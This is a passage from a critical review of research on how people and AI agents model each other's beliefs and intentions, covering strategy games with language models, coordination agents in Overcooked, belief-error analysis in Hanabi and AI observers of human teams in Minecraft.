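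Researchers at Stanford have recorded single neurons in both monkeys' cingulate cortices during a prisoner's dilemma. *Neuronal-Level Underpinnings of Interbrain Synchronization During Social Interactions*, their conference abstract, reports that neurons in the two brains were more strongly correlated than in either randomly shuffled data or data shuffled to preserve the feedback that both monkeys saw about their decisions. The second comparison is stricter because it controls for the most obvious shared input, but it doesn't rule out slower influences, such as both monkeys growing tired or losing interest in the reward during the session. The researchers interpret the remaining synchrony as reflecting a richer social context. To connect it with modelling the opponent, they would need to show that it involves the neurons that predict the opponent's choices, and that it weakens when those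 predictions fail.

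## People and language models predicting each other in strategy games

Many earlier experimenters presented an algorithm as a person because people seem to think differently about machines. In 2001, McCabe and colleagues scanned people who played trust games with a person or a computer. The more cooperative players had more prefrontal activity when their partner was a person than when it was a computer. In 2008, Krach and colleagues had people play the prisoner's dilemma with a person, two robots and a laptop. All four opponents played at random, but players had more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and right temporoparietal junction the more human the opponent seemed.

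An opponent that plays at random or follows fixed odds has no beliefs worth modelling. People have more reason to wonder what a machine expects of them if it learns from their moves or can explain game theory.

### Playing against a learning algorithm

In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had people play against simple learning algorithms. The "AI" in the title refers to these algorithms, not to language models. The working paper is undated but cites research from 2023.

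The researchers designed a game in which both players earn the same on average at the Nash equilibrium, but one of them must resist temptation to reach it. The payoffs below are an example, with Player 1's points listed first.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays a | 0, 100 | 50, 0 |
| Player 1 plays b | 100, 0 | 0, 50 |

Player 1 can get 100 points only when Player 2 plays A, so Player 2 should play A in only a third of rounds. Player 1 then averages 33 points from either action and can't gain by favoring one. But A is also Player 2's only chance of 100 points, so Player 2 should usually avoid the action with the biggest prize. Player 1 doesn't have this conflict, because b offers the biggest prize and should be played in two thirds of rounds.

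Sixty-four students in Lyon first played the game against each other, for 100 rounds with each of two opponents. In the first block, Player 2s chose A 48% of the time. Only 15% of them outscored their opponents over the experiment. (The paper's methods section says that Player 2 should choose A two thirds of the time, but this must be a slip, because the results treat 48% as too often.)

Player 1s chose option a 40% of the time. With the payoffs above, and ignoring any patterns from round to round, these frequencies would earn Player 1 about 39 points per round and Player 2 about 35, compared with 33 each at equilibrium. Player 2 would earn less than Player 1 but slightly more than at equilibrium, which may explain why Player 2s who stayed closer to equilibrium narrowed the gap with their opponents but did not earn more.

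The influence model best fitted most people's choices. Simpler models, mainly fictitious play, fitted about a third of people better.

In Trento, another 76 students played against algorithms. The researchers truthfully told them that their opponent was an algorithm that adapted to their choices. It used fictitious play in one block and the influence model in the other, with settings based on the average player in Lyon. Player 1s earned more and stayed closer to equilibrium against fictitious play. Player 2s did about equally well against both.

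People in Trento earned about as much against the algorithms as the Lyon students had earned against each other. But among Player 1s who reasoned more strategically, the influence model fitted those in Trento better than those in Lyon. People may think harder about a machine, but the difference could also arise because the two groups came from different universities, or because an algorithm with average settings is a more uniform opponent than a group of students. To isolate the effect of knowing that the opponent is a machine, the researchers would have to tell some participants that the same algorithm was a person.

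Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, also told participants truthfully whether they were playing a bot or a person, this time at rock-paper-scissors. One bot repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, copied the move that had just beaten it. A participant who had just won with rock could therefore expect the bot to play rock next, and play paper. Participants predicted this bot best, a bot that followed the rule less strictly second best, and other people worst. Differences in how regularly each opponent played are enough to explain this order, whatever participants believed about machines.

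### Guessing what a language model will guess

In the p-beauty contest, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to p times the average. If p is 2/3, the target cannot be above 66 (rounding down), so there is no good reason to pick a higher number. If everyone realises this, the average is at most 66 and the target at most 44. If everyone realises that too, the target is at most 29. Repeating this reasoning gives 19, 12, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, which is the Nash equilibrium.

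A player who reasons that she should pick 0 can still lose. Suppose the other two players in a group of three pick 10 and 90. If she picks 0, the average is about 33 and the target, two-thirds of the average, is about 22, so the player who picked 10 wins. Her best choice depends on how far she expects the others to reason.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played this three-player game for a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average choice was 29 against students and 23 against the language models. Half of them chose a lower number against the models than against students, while more than a third chose a higher one. The number of people choosing zero rose from three against students to eleven against the models.

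Six of those eleven said that the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate so that all three players could share the prize. This is a surprising reason to choose zero, because the players can share the prize by all picking the same number, whatever it is, and sharing does not make the prize larger. But if they all pick the same number above zero, any one of them could win the whole prize by picking one lower. Choosing zero therefore also protects a player who hopes for cooperation from being betrayed.

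The evidence that people treated the models differently is weaker than it appears from the averages. Everyone played against students first, so some may have chosen lower numbers against the models because they had thought more about the game by then. In three of the four sessions, participants had played several versions of the contest before choosing a number against students. In those sessions, the average fell by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.153), and the rise in zeros was borderline (p = 0.066). Barak and Costa-Gomes also report that the best strategic reasoners were more likely than others to choose zero against the models. That difference was borderline too, and the paper gives the number of these reasoners as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

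Participants played against real answers from ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which the researchers had collected two months earlier. Both models had chosen 50, and ChatGPT had confused the contest with a different game. Every number from 0 to 49 wins against two players who pick 50, so participants who chose zero because they expected deep reasoning won even though they were wrong about the models. Both models are now out of date, and people's expectations may have changed since.

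### One opponent with three labels

Changing the opponent's label while keeping the opponent the same is a cleaner test of what people expect of machines. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people each play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma under each of three labels. The researchers told players that one opponent was a person, one was an AI following rules written by programmers, and one was a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo, so only the last label was true. Players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player nothing.

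| Label | Rounds in which participants cooperated | Decision time compared with "rule-based AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 54.0% | 21% longer |
| Language model | 47.7% | 7% longer |
| Rule-based AI | 47.5% | – |

People cooperated more and thought for longer when they believed they were playing a person. They cooperated almost equally with opponents labelled as a language model and those labelled as a rule-based AI. But when asked which AI they had rewarded or punished more, 87% named the language model, and 63% said they were keener to outscore it than the rule-based AI.

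The label may also have changed how GPT-4 Turbo played, because the model saw the participant's choice after every round. If someone who distrusted machines defected early, the model might have defected in return, which would have seemed to confirm the distrust. The gap of six or seven percentage points therefore reflects both people's initial attitudes and any effect those attitudes had on the model's play.

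Most of the gap came from men, who cooperated in 58% of rounds with the supposed person and 42% with the supposed rule-based AI. Women cooperated with the supposed rule-based AI in 53% of rounds. With only 15 people in each group, another study could easily fail to find this difference. The order of the games is also unclear, because the article describes it as random but elsewhere puts the supposed person in the third game.

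Jiang and colleagues report that participants showed more "trust restoration tolerance" towards the supposed person than towards the supposed language model. They define this measure as how much conciliation the opponent had to offer before the participant forgave a breakdown in cooperation. A higher score therefore seems to mean that participants were slower to forgive the supposed person, which is the opposite of what the name suggests.

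The lower cooperation with supposed machines is compatible with what some of Barak and Costa-Gomes's participants said, that they expected models to cooperate, because people who expect cooperation don't always return it. In any single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is sure that her opponent will cooperate can earn 5 points instead of 3 by defecting.

### How well language models predict an opponent

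In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play the same games, then fitted the influence model and competing models to the choices of both. In the inspection game, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a DeepSeek chat model, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 played the employee for 150 rounds. An algorithm based on the influence model played the employer. The 67 human participants faced the same algorithm but believed it was a person.

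The researchers also tried a prompt that asked a language model to predict the employer's next move before choosing its own. They did not use this prompt with GPT-5, which already reasons before it answers. The table shows average earnings per round.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | Prediction prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | – |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
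| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

In Hsieh and colleagues' version of the game, a win pays 50 and a loss pays nothing, so an employee who tossed a coin every round would average 25. People and GPT-5 did slightly better, while the other models did much worse with the ordinary prompt. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked in more than 95% of rounds, which made them easy for the employer to catch.

The prediction prompt raised all three models' earnings, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and it earned about as much as a player choosing by coin toss. Gemini's predictions were worse than chance, so it would have earned more by assuming the opposite of what it predicted. The prompt seems to have helped DeepSeek and Gemini mainly by making their play less one-sided, rather than by helping them predict the employer.

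The influence model best fitted the choices of people and GPT-5, and also those of GPT-4.1 and Gemini when they were given the prediction prompt. Gemini's results show that a player's choices can fit a model of second-order beliefs even if the player doesn't predict the opponent well. People who gave more weight to second-order beliefs also earned more. The researchers could not test this properly in the language models because different runs of the same model were too similar.

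The best-fitting model can also describe behavior poorly. Reinforcement learning fit DeepSeek's choices best with the ordinary prompt. But in simulations of new games, the fitted model worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek had worked in about 1%. The influence model described GPT-5 much better. It reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and how much it earned, although it switched actions in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5.

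GPT-5 outscored people in rock-paper-scissors against algorithms at levels 0, 1 and 2, and its lead grew with the opponent's level. Each match lasted 40 rounds, and the moves were renamed J, Q and Z because language models tend to favour some of the usual names. People and DeepSeek both did worse against higher-level opponents, but DeepSeek's scores fell much more steeply. The prediction prompt reduced DeepSeek's decline but did not significantly change its overall score.

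The conditions favoured GPT-5, which had a written record of the last ten rounds and no time limit, while people had to remember earlier rounds and choose within three seconds. Each run of GPT-5 also faced only one opponent, and the researchers combined three runs into one simulated participant. People played all three opponents one after another, so they may have carried habits from one game to the next.

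Sohail and colleagues used Buergi and colleagues' model to estimate whether players reasoned one level deeper than their opponents. GPT-5 reliably did so against all three opponents, but for people the evidence was clear only against level 0. In Buergi and colleagues' study, about 80% of participants had adapted to every level. Players who more often adapted their reasoning to the opponent did not score significantly higher, whether they were people, GPT-5 or DeepSeek, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's success came from correctly judging how deeply its opponents reasoned.

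The tests took place between August and October 2025. The preprint dates from August 2026 but includes no newer models, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Keeping several theories of an opponent

The prediction prompt asks a model for a single guess each round. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, instead had GPT-4o keep several theories of its opponent and score them. A theory is a short description of a strategy, such as "the opponent copies my last move". In every round, GPT-4o uses each of the three highest-scoring theories to predict the opponent's move. A theory's score V then changes according to

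V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. This is another prediction-error update. The agent relies on a theory once its score reaches 0.7, and if several theories qualify, it takes a vote among their predictions.

If a theory starts at zero, correct predictions raise its score to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, so it needs four in a row to qualify. One mistake then lowers its score to 0.23, and would lower even a perfect score of 1 to 0.4.

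This makes the method best suited to opponents with rigid habits. A theory that is right 80% of the time would be useful in rock-paper-scissors, where a random guess is right a third of the time. But its average score would be only 0.6, so the agent would keep dropping it. Bayes' rule, with some allowance for random moves, would still favour it over worse theories.

After each round, the agent also considers its regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best reply to the opponent's move would have earned. When choosing a strategy, it weighs this regret against the payoffs it predicts. An earlier method without this step got stuck in mutual defection against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Liu and colleagues credit reflection on past rounds with restoring cooperation.

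The regret formula cannot explain this result, because defecting always earns more than cooperating in a single round, so cooperating always has some regret and defecting has none. If the agent learned to cooperate, it must have done so another way, perhaps through GPT-4o reasoning in words about the game's history.

In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o on its own earned the most against three of the six opponents. The full method had a clearer advantage in Colonel Blotto, where two players divide their troops among several battlefields and the player who wins more battlefields wins the round. Its lead grew as the number of units increased from three to six, at which point each player has 28 ways to divide them among three battlefields. The method also did best overall in rock-paper-scissors, although the earlier method did about as well against opponents that always played the same move. All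 these results are averages over five runs with GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues did not test other language models or human opponents.

The paper argues mathematically that the agent will settle on the best reply if the opponent's strategy stays the same and is among the theories the agent considers. Most of the test opponents followed fixed rules, such as always playing rock or repeating the agent's last move. A person who was also trying to predict the agent would change strategy while learning, so a theory the agent had just accepted might already be out of date.

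## Cooking together: AI partners in Overcooked

Researchers use a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to study how partners fail when they misjudge each other. Two players make onion soup by putting three onions in a pot, waiting while the soup cooks, putting it on a plate and carrying it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 time steps. The players cannot talk, so each has to infer the other's plan from the other's actions. Because they share a score, both lose if each expects the other to fetch the plates.

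Different kitchens call for different kinds of cooperation. In one, a counter divides the room, and one cook has to pass onions across it to the other. In another, the room is so cramped that the cooks keep getting in each other's way. Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced this version of the game in 2019, and it has become a standard test of zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a partner one has never trained with. It suits this use because people can play it too, and the score is a count of deliveries.

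Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained only with copies of themselves, a method called self-play, coordinated poorly with people. Agents did better when they had trained with a model of human play that was learned from data.

### Private conventions

In self-play, both partners learn at the same time and get used to each other's habits. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simple signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, A to D. Bob then either guesses the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong, or passes for zero points. Afterwards he learns the number.

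A pair that trains together settles on a private code, such as A for 1 and B for 2, and can earn all 16 points. There are 24 such codes, all equally good. If Bob meets an Alice with a randomly chosen code and sticks to his own, he is right a quarter of the time and scores −8 points on average. He could instead earn at least 13 points by passing the first time he saw each signal and remembering what it turned out to mean. He would need to pass at most three times, because he could work out the last signal by elimination. He has no reason to learn this strategy in self-play, because his training partner never uses an unfamiliar code.

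Agents that train together in Overcooked develop similar codes. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar et al., 2026) used a version of the game with three salads, each of which needs one ingredient from each cook's side of the room. Agents that had trained together always delivered a salad, but with partners from other training runs they succeeded only 19% of the time. Some pairs failed because the two agents had learned to make different salads. But even agents that had learned to make the same salad often failed together, so they must also have come to rely on arbitrary details of how their training partners worked.

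### Moves that people can read

Training with a model of human play gives an agent a more realistic partner, but that partner usually behaves the same way whatever the agent seems to be doing. Real people watch their partner and adjust. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person and an AI who need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. The person is closest to the hydrant. An AI that expects her to take it whatever the AI does has to make a long trip to the extinguisher. If she watches the AI's movements, it can head for the hydrant and she will fetch the extinguisher instead, which is quicker overall.

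Yu and colleagues tested the idea in a simpler setting than Overcooked. A person and an AI moved around an eight-by-eight grid. Each could go to their own star or their own triangle, and they scored only if both reached the same kind of shape without colliding.

The researchers built their model of people in two steps, following the level-k scheme. They first recorded 190 people who had been told which shape to reach, and trained a neural network to predict each move from the position and the goal. This network is the level 0 player, which has a goal but ignores the other player's intentions. It predicted 79% of the moves of people it had not trained on, while a model that always takes the shortest path predicted 45%. The gap may make people look worse at navigating than they are, because a grid often has several shortest paths and the model may have predicted a different one from the one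 the person took.

A level 1 player assumes that her partner is at level 0 and uses Bayes' rule to infer his goal from his moves, as in the rescuer example. If she instead assumed that he always took the shortest path, a single detour would make her rule out his true goal.

An AI can use this model to choose moves that reveal its goal. Yu and colleagues trained some agents with a bonus for moves that would lead the model to infer the right goal. They then showed 300 people short sequences of moves by different agents. People identified the goals of ordinary agents only 55–60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They did better with agents trained with the bonus, and best when that training had used the level 1 model based on real human moves.

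For the main experiment, the researchers trained three agents. The "Belief-AI" trained with simulated level 1 partners, who respond to what its moves suggest. The "Behaviour-AI" trained with level 0 partners, and the third agent trained by self-play. The table shows the average team reward with three kinds of simulated person.

| Simulated person | Self-play AI | Behaviour-AI | Belief-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
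| Plays like the self-play AI | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Ignores the AI's intentions (level 0) | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Infers the AI's goal (level 1) | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Belief-AI does best with partners who infer its goal from its moves, but does worse than Behaviour-AI with partners who don't. Its advantage with real people therefore depends on whether they try to do this.

Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 400 people to play 30 games each with one of five AIs. Belief-AI's teams scored highest, significantly above Behaviour-AI's (p < 0.0001). Behaviour-AI's teams outscored the self-play agent's (p < 0.0001), but did no better than those of an agent trained with a varied population of simulated partners. Yu and colleagues plot the scores but report no effect sizes, and a small p-value does not show that a gain is large. A separate experiment with 300 people on a smaller grid gave the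 same ranking of the three agents.

One layout shows how the advantage arises. Belief-AI moved upwards, clearly towards its star, and 10 of 12 people went to their own star. The self-play agent moved downwards, which revealed little about where it was going, and only 5 of 13 people ended up at the same shape as the agent. In another layout, most of the AIs waited for the person to show a preference, and Belief-AI did no better than the self-play agent.

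The belief model itself is less impressive. In a test where 200 people judged which of two goals an agent was heading for, the model agreed with their answers 58% of the time. People identified the correct goal 59% of the time, so assuming that they were always right would have predicted their answers slightly better. The model was also overconfident. Its average loss was 0.75, where lower is better and always giving each goal a 50% chance would score 0.69, assuming the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual. Belief-AI may not need a precise model of what people think, though, because an agent that makes an obvious move towards its goal will help any partner who is paying attention.

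### Recognising a type of partner

Ni and colleagues instead have the AI work out what its partner is doing. The usual method trains one agent with a large population of simulated partners. They argue that such an agent tends to learn a compromise strategy that works tolerably with everyone. Their own agent has several specialist strategies and chooses between them during the game.

To build the specialists, the researchers first trained ten pairs of cooks, giving each cook random extra rewards for actions such as picking up plates so that they developed different styles. They then measured how similar two pairs were by how well their members worked together after swapping partners:

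similarity = (sum of the two mixed teams' scores) / (sum of the two original teams' scores)

If two pairs score 200 points each, and the teams formed by swapping partners score 40 and 60, the pairs' similarity is (40 + 60)/(200 + 200) = 0.25. An algorithm groups similar pairs into clusters, and a specialist trains with each cluster.

To choose a specialist, the agent uses neural networks that estimate the probability of each intention its partner might have. Ni and colleagues define an intention as the partner's next pick-up or put-down, such as putting an onion in a particular pot, and distinguish 44 of them. One network is trained on all the clusters, and each of the others on a single cluster. The agent adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between each cluster network's predictions and those of the general network, and picks the specialist for the cluster with the smallest total.

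For example, suppose that after observing the partner, the general network gives "fetch an onion" a probability of 0.8. A cluster network that gives it 0.7 has a divergence of 0.03, while one that gives it 0.2 has a divergence of 0.83, so the agent would choose the first cluster's specialist. Like the controller in Philippe and colleagues' card game, this method never directly checks which predictions came true. It depends on the general network having interpreted the partner's behaviour correctly.

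All the test partners were simulated. Alongside cooks it had never played with, the agent matched or beat the single compromise agent in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the room. Its lead in one difficult kitchen grew as the researchers increased the number of training partners from 5 to 75.

It is unclear how much the agent benefits from inferring intentions specifically. A version that predicted only basic actions, such as moving left or right, scored nearly as well as the one with 44 intentions. The agent may mostly need to recognise a familiar style of play, which it could do from almost any regularity in the partner's behaviour.

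The agent also did better when it used all its past observations instead of only recent moves. Using the full history makes sense when a partner's style never changes, but a person who notices that the AI has taken over the onions may start fetching plates. The agent would then misjudge the person's role because of the old evidence. The training labels have a similar weakness, because they are only reliable if a cook never changes his mind on the way to the onions.

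### Partners who adapt in turn

If both partners adapt, they can fail to coordinate, like two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping aside in the same direction. To avoid this, Biswas and colleagues train agents in stages. Level 0 agents are simple programs that each make one particular salad whatever happens. Level 1 agents learn to adapt to these programs by training with them. The final, level 2 agent trains with ten level 1 agents that no longer learn but still respond to what it does.

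The stages produced a division of labour that nobody had programmed. A level 1 agent does not know which salad its partner will make, so it learned to wait, and it committed to a recipe after its partner in 86% of games. The level 2 agent learned to lead these partners. It committed first in 80% of games, and in those games the partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe 84% of the time.

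Keeping the lower level fixed is meant to prevent private codes, since the partners cannot change their habits to suit the agent. Biswas and colleagues prove that no such code can arise if the level 0 programs have none and each later agent learns to play as well as possible with every training partner. Real training only approximates the best possible play, but the level 2 agent's success rate still fell by only 14 percentage points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 81 points for agents that had trained together.

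With new simulated partners at level 1, the agent succeeded 82% of the time, while the same design trained only with level 0 programs succeeded 63% of the time. Five other agent designs also improved when trained in stages, one of them from 35% to 92%, so the benefit comes more from the training partners than from how an agent represents them. The researchers found a similar benefit in a different game, in which two agents must stand beside the same fruit and pick it together.

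They also tested the agent with 25 people, who each played ten games with it and ten with PACE, a rival agent trained with partners that do not adapt. Teams delivered a salad in 79.6% of games with the level 2 agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). The standardised effect size (the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between people) was 0.48, which is moderate. The estimate is imprecise, since the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 51 percentage points for the difference.

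Success with the level 2 agent also rose over each run of five games, but stayed flat with PACE. Biswas and colleagues see this as evidence that their agent adapts to people. It could also mean that people found the level 2 agent easier to learn, since it tends to make its choice early. In simulation, PACE reached 83% when trained in stages, so testing that version with people would show more clearly whether the training explains the difference.

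### Does a high score show cooperation?

An agent that leads may not need to infer anything about its partner. If every partner can make every salad and most of them wait, the agent could score well by picking up a tomato every time and letting the partner follow.

*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group at Arizona State University, raises a related doubt about Overcooked in general. Two cooks in an open kitchen can each make their own soup and earn a high score while ignoring each other. The paper proposes measuring "constructive interdependence", or how much the partners rely on each other's actions to reach the shared goal. The researchers paired leading agents with simulated people and real participants. Interdependence was consistently low, even for agents that earlier researchers had called cooperative because of their high scores. Teams with higher scores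 did not necessarily work together more.

Low interdependence is sometimes appropriate. If two cooks can make more soup separately than together, a good partner should leave the other alone, and knowing when to do so may require understanding what the other is doing. Still, the result shows that a high score in such a kitchen is poor evidence of cooperation. In the salad kitchen, every delivery requires both cooks, so the score measures a kind of cooperation, but it doesn't show whether the agent understood its partner or the partner simply followed the agent.

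A harder version of the salad kitchen distinguishes the two explanations better. It has six recipes, and each simulated partner can make only two of them, so there are three types of partner. An agent that always chose the same recipe would fail with two of the three types. Biswas and colleagues' agent succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 28–41% for agents trained with partners that do not adapt.

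GPT-6.1, a language model from OpenAI, was also tested in both kitchens. It succeeded 89% of the time when its partners could make everything, better than the level 2 agent's 82%, but only 33% of the time when they couldn't. That rate rose from 16% in the first game with a partner to 46% in the fifth, so it learned something about each partner, but slowly.

Biswas and colleagues describe how their agent learns what a partner can make. It picks up an ingredient and holds it while watching the partner's reaction. Partners who can use the ingredient respond after about 12 steps, compared with about 29 steps for those who can't. The agent can then switch to a different recipe before putting anything on the plate.

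This within-game test rarely saves a game, however. The agent's first ingredient suited its partner 87% of the time. When it didn't, the agent switched to a suitable ingredient in 61% of those games, and only 21% of those switches led to a delivery. These figures imply that switching rescued fewer than 2% of all games. Memory probably matters more, because the agent plays five games in a row with each partner. An agent that guessed at random in the first game and remembered the partner's type in the other four would also choose a suitable ingredient 87% of the time. Whether it switches or remembers, the agent has to learn something about its partner from the partner's behaviour, which makes this the best evidence of inference in these kitchens. The partners were all simulated, and Biswas and colleagues tested people only with an agent from the three-salad task in the easier kitchen.

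### When accurate beliefs are not enough

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) argue in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* that measuring how accurately an agent infers its partner's intentions, instead of measuring the score, would not show whether the agent is a good teammate either. Their experiments use simulated teams in cooperative games other than Overcooked, but the argument applies to any agent that acts on its beliefs about others.

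Accuracy matters more when mistakes are expensive. Let a be the probability that a belief is right, and count acting on a correct belief as a gain of 1. If acting on a wrong belief loses L, compared with ignoring one's beliefs altogether, then

average benefit = a − (1 − a) × L

which is positive only if a is greater than L/(1 + L). Suppose a cook saves ten steps by correctly guessing that his partner needs an onion. If a wrong guess costs ten steps, he should act on guesses that are right more than half the time. If it costs thirty because he blocks the only route to the pot, they have to be right more than three quarters of the time.

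Beaumaster and Schrater found the same pattern in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. They gave each player one of two secret conventions for interpreting hints, so a teammate had to infer which one applied. When the game allowed four mistakes, acting on these inferences helped if they were more than 62% accurate. When the first mistake ended the game, they had to be more than 85% accurate.

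A team's performance also depends on whether its members make the same mistakes, so the accuracy of each member isn't enough to predict it. Suppose two helpers each misread a cook 20% of the time, and an order fails only if both do. If their errors are independent, 4% of orders fail. If they always make the same errors, 20% fail. The effect reverses when one misreading is enough to ruin an order, because independent errors then ruin 36% of orders, while shared errors still ruin 20%.

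Language models turned out to share many of their errors. Beaumaster and Schrater had several models read the opening of a Hanabi game and infer each player's convention. For players who had received a hint, the error rate fell from 32% with GPT-5.4-mini to 11.5% with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer and stronger model. But the probability that three copies of a model all misread the same player fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies had made independent errors, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. The number of independent observers that would fail together as rarely is

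ln P(all wrong) / ln P(one wrong) = ln 0.09 / ln 0.115 = 1.11

So three copies of Opus 5.5 were barely better than one at avoiding a misreading they all shared. Several kitchen robots running the same model could have the same weakness.

Accuracy can also be too strict a standard, because a team can score well even if its members' beliefs about each other are often wrong. In a game about assigning workers to tasks, simple classifiers identified workers' hidden preferences only 42–53% of the time. For their guesses to be useful, they would have needed at least 66% accuracy if errors were independent and did typical harm. Yet acting on the guesses improved the result in 33 of 35 cases, mainly because the classifiers almost never made the kind of mistake that did serious harm.

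Ni and colleagues' Overcooked results may show the same mismatch. A rival method, which also chose between specialists and used Bayes' rule to do so, more often took the action that the partner's original teammate would have taken, but Ni and colleagues' agent scored higher on average. Matching the original teammate is only a rough measure of how well an agent understands its partner.

Beaumaster and Schrater propose a test that uses three things: how often each belief is wrong, what each error costs, and how much worse or better it is when two beliefs are wrong together:

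estimated benefit = benefit with no errors + Σ P(belief wrong) × effect + Σ P(both wrong) × extra effect of the pair

To estimate the effects of harmful errors, the researchers put deliberate errors into simulated games. In 57 cases with language models, judging by accuracy let through about three clearly harmful uses per trial on average, while the new test let through none. However, the new test also rejected more uses that would have helped. When enough games were available, running the team and measuring its score led to better decisions overall. In Hanabi, about 40 games were enough to match the new test and 80 to beat it.

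Of the 73 predictions from the theory that Beaumaster and Schrater registered in advance, 48 held and 21 failed. One failed prediction was that shared errors would help in Hanabi when a single mistake ended the game; the benefits and harms cancelled out. The proposed test would also be hard to use in Overcooked with a human partner. It needs a simulator in which researchers can give an agent a chosen wrong belief and see what the team does next, so it would need a model of how the person reacts to the AI's mistakes.

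## Observing and assisting people in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game whose world is made of blocks that players can break and place. Researchers have used it to study software that observes and advises a team of people, and software that helps a person build something without being given the person's goal.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work on teams in a four-year programme. DARPA's *ASIST* describes the aim as AI that can infer what its human partners want and know, predict what they will need, and act on this. According to Arizona State University's *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), researchers there collected data from 1,160 games, the largest public dataset on teams of people and AI.

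### Who believes what about a marker

*Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the task, in which three people have 15 minutes to rescue victims from a collapsed office building. A medic can treat a regular victim alone for 10 points. A critical victim is worth 50 points, but all three players have to gather round before the medic can start. Engineers clear rubble and searchers move victims. The players talk to each other and can leave numbered marker blocks outside rooms.

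The researchers gave the players different information without telling them it differed. Each player's map showed victims and rubble in different parts of the building. Two players had a legend in which marker 1 meant "no victim" and marker 2 meant "regular victim", while the third player's legend reversed these meanings. If Red has the reversed legend and leaves a 1 outside a room with a victim, Blue will think the room has no victim and may walk past. Because the researchers assigned the legends, they could check whether an observer correctly worked out who had which one.

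*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) presents ToMCAT, an agent built for this problem. It tracks which victims appear on each player's screen and which markers the player then puts down. As a simplified example, suppose players follow their own legend 80% of the time, and each is equally likely to have the odd legend. Red sees a regular victim and puts down a 1. This has probability 0.8 if Red has the odd legend and 0.2 if someone else does, so the probability that Red has it rises from 0.33 to 0.67. If Blue then marks a regular victim with a 2, that probability rises to 0.76.

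This reasoning fails if the players have already compared legends. In a team that has agreed to use 1 for victims, every player marks victims with a 1, regardless of their own legend. ToMCAT therefore also estimates which legend the team has adopted.

ToMCAT identified the player with the odd legend in 65% of 52 missions, compared with 33% for guessing. On 12 further missions, it was right in five (41%) and human observers were right in four (33%). The comparison was slightly unfair to the observers, because Soares and colleagues pooled the observers' answers and counted a tie as wrong. Most of ToMCAT's mistakes came from players who hardly used markers or had invented their own meanings for them, such as one who used marker 2 for rooms with rubble.

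ToMCAT does not use the players' speech. Li, Le and colleagues added it in *Sequential Theory of Mind Modeling in Team Search and Rescue Tasks*, assuming that players rarely change a marker's meaning without mentioning it. A language model picks out remarks about markers, and a second network uses each player's actions between those remarks to estimate which meanings the player is using. Its estimates were right 70.5% of the time on four missions it had not trained on. The majority vote of observers recruited online was right 58.5% of the time, although the best tenth of them scored at least 77.8%.

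These figures are for slightly different tasks. The observers had to work out which legend each player had received, while the network had to work out which meanings the player was currently using. Two thirds of players start with the common legend. If most of them kept to it, always answering "the common legend" would be right about two thirds of the time, so 70.5% may be only a small improvement on that.

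### Software against human observers

Freeman and colleagues compared six agents from different research groups with human observers on 24 missions. Some agents used Bayesian inference and others used neural networks. The four tests were predicting the team's final score, working out who had which map, working out who had which legend, and predicting whether the player with the odd legend would enter a room that a teammate had marked. The last is a variant of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to say where Sally will look for a toy that someone moved while she was away.

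The human observers outperformed every agent on all four tests, slightly on some and significantly on others. No agent was consistently better than the rest. Averaged over the tests, the human observers scored 0.47 above chance and the agents 0.35. According to the abstract, every agent beat chance, but according to the main text this was true "in nearly all cases".

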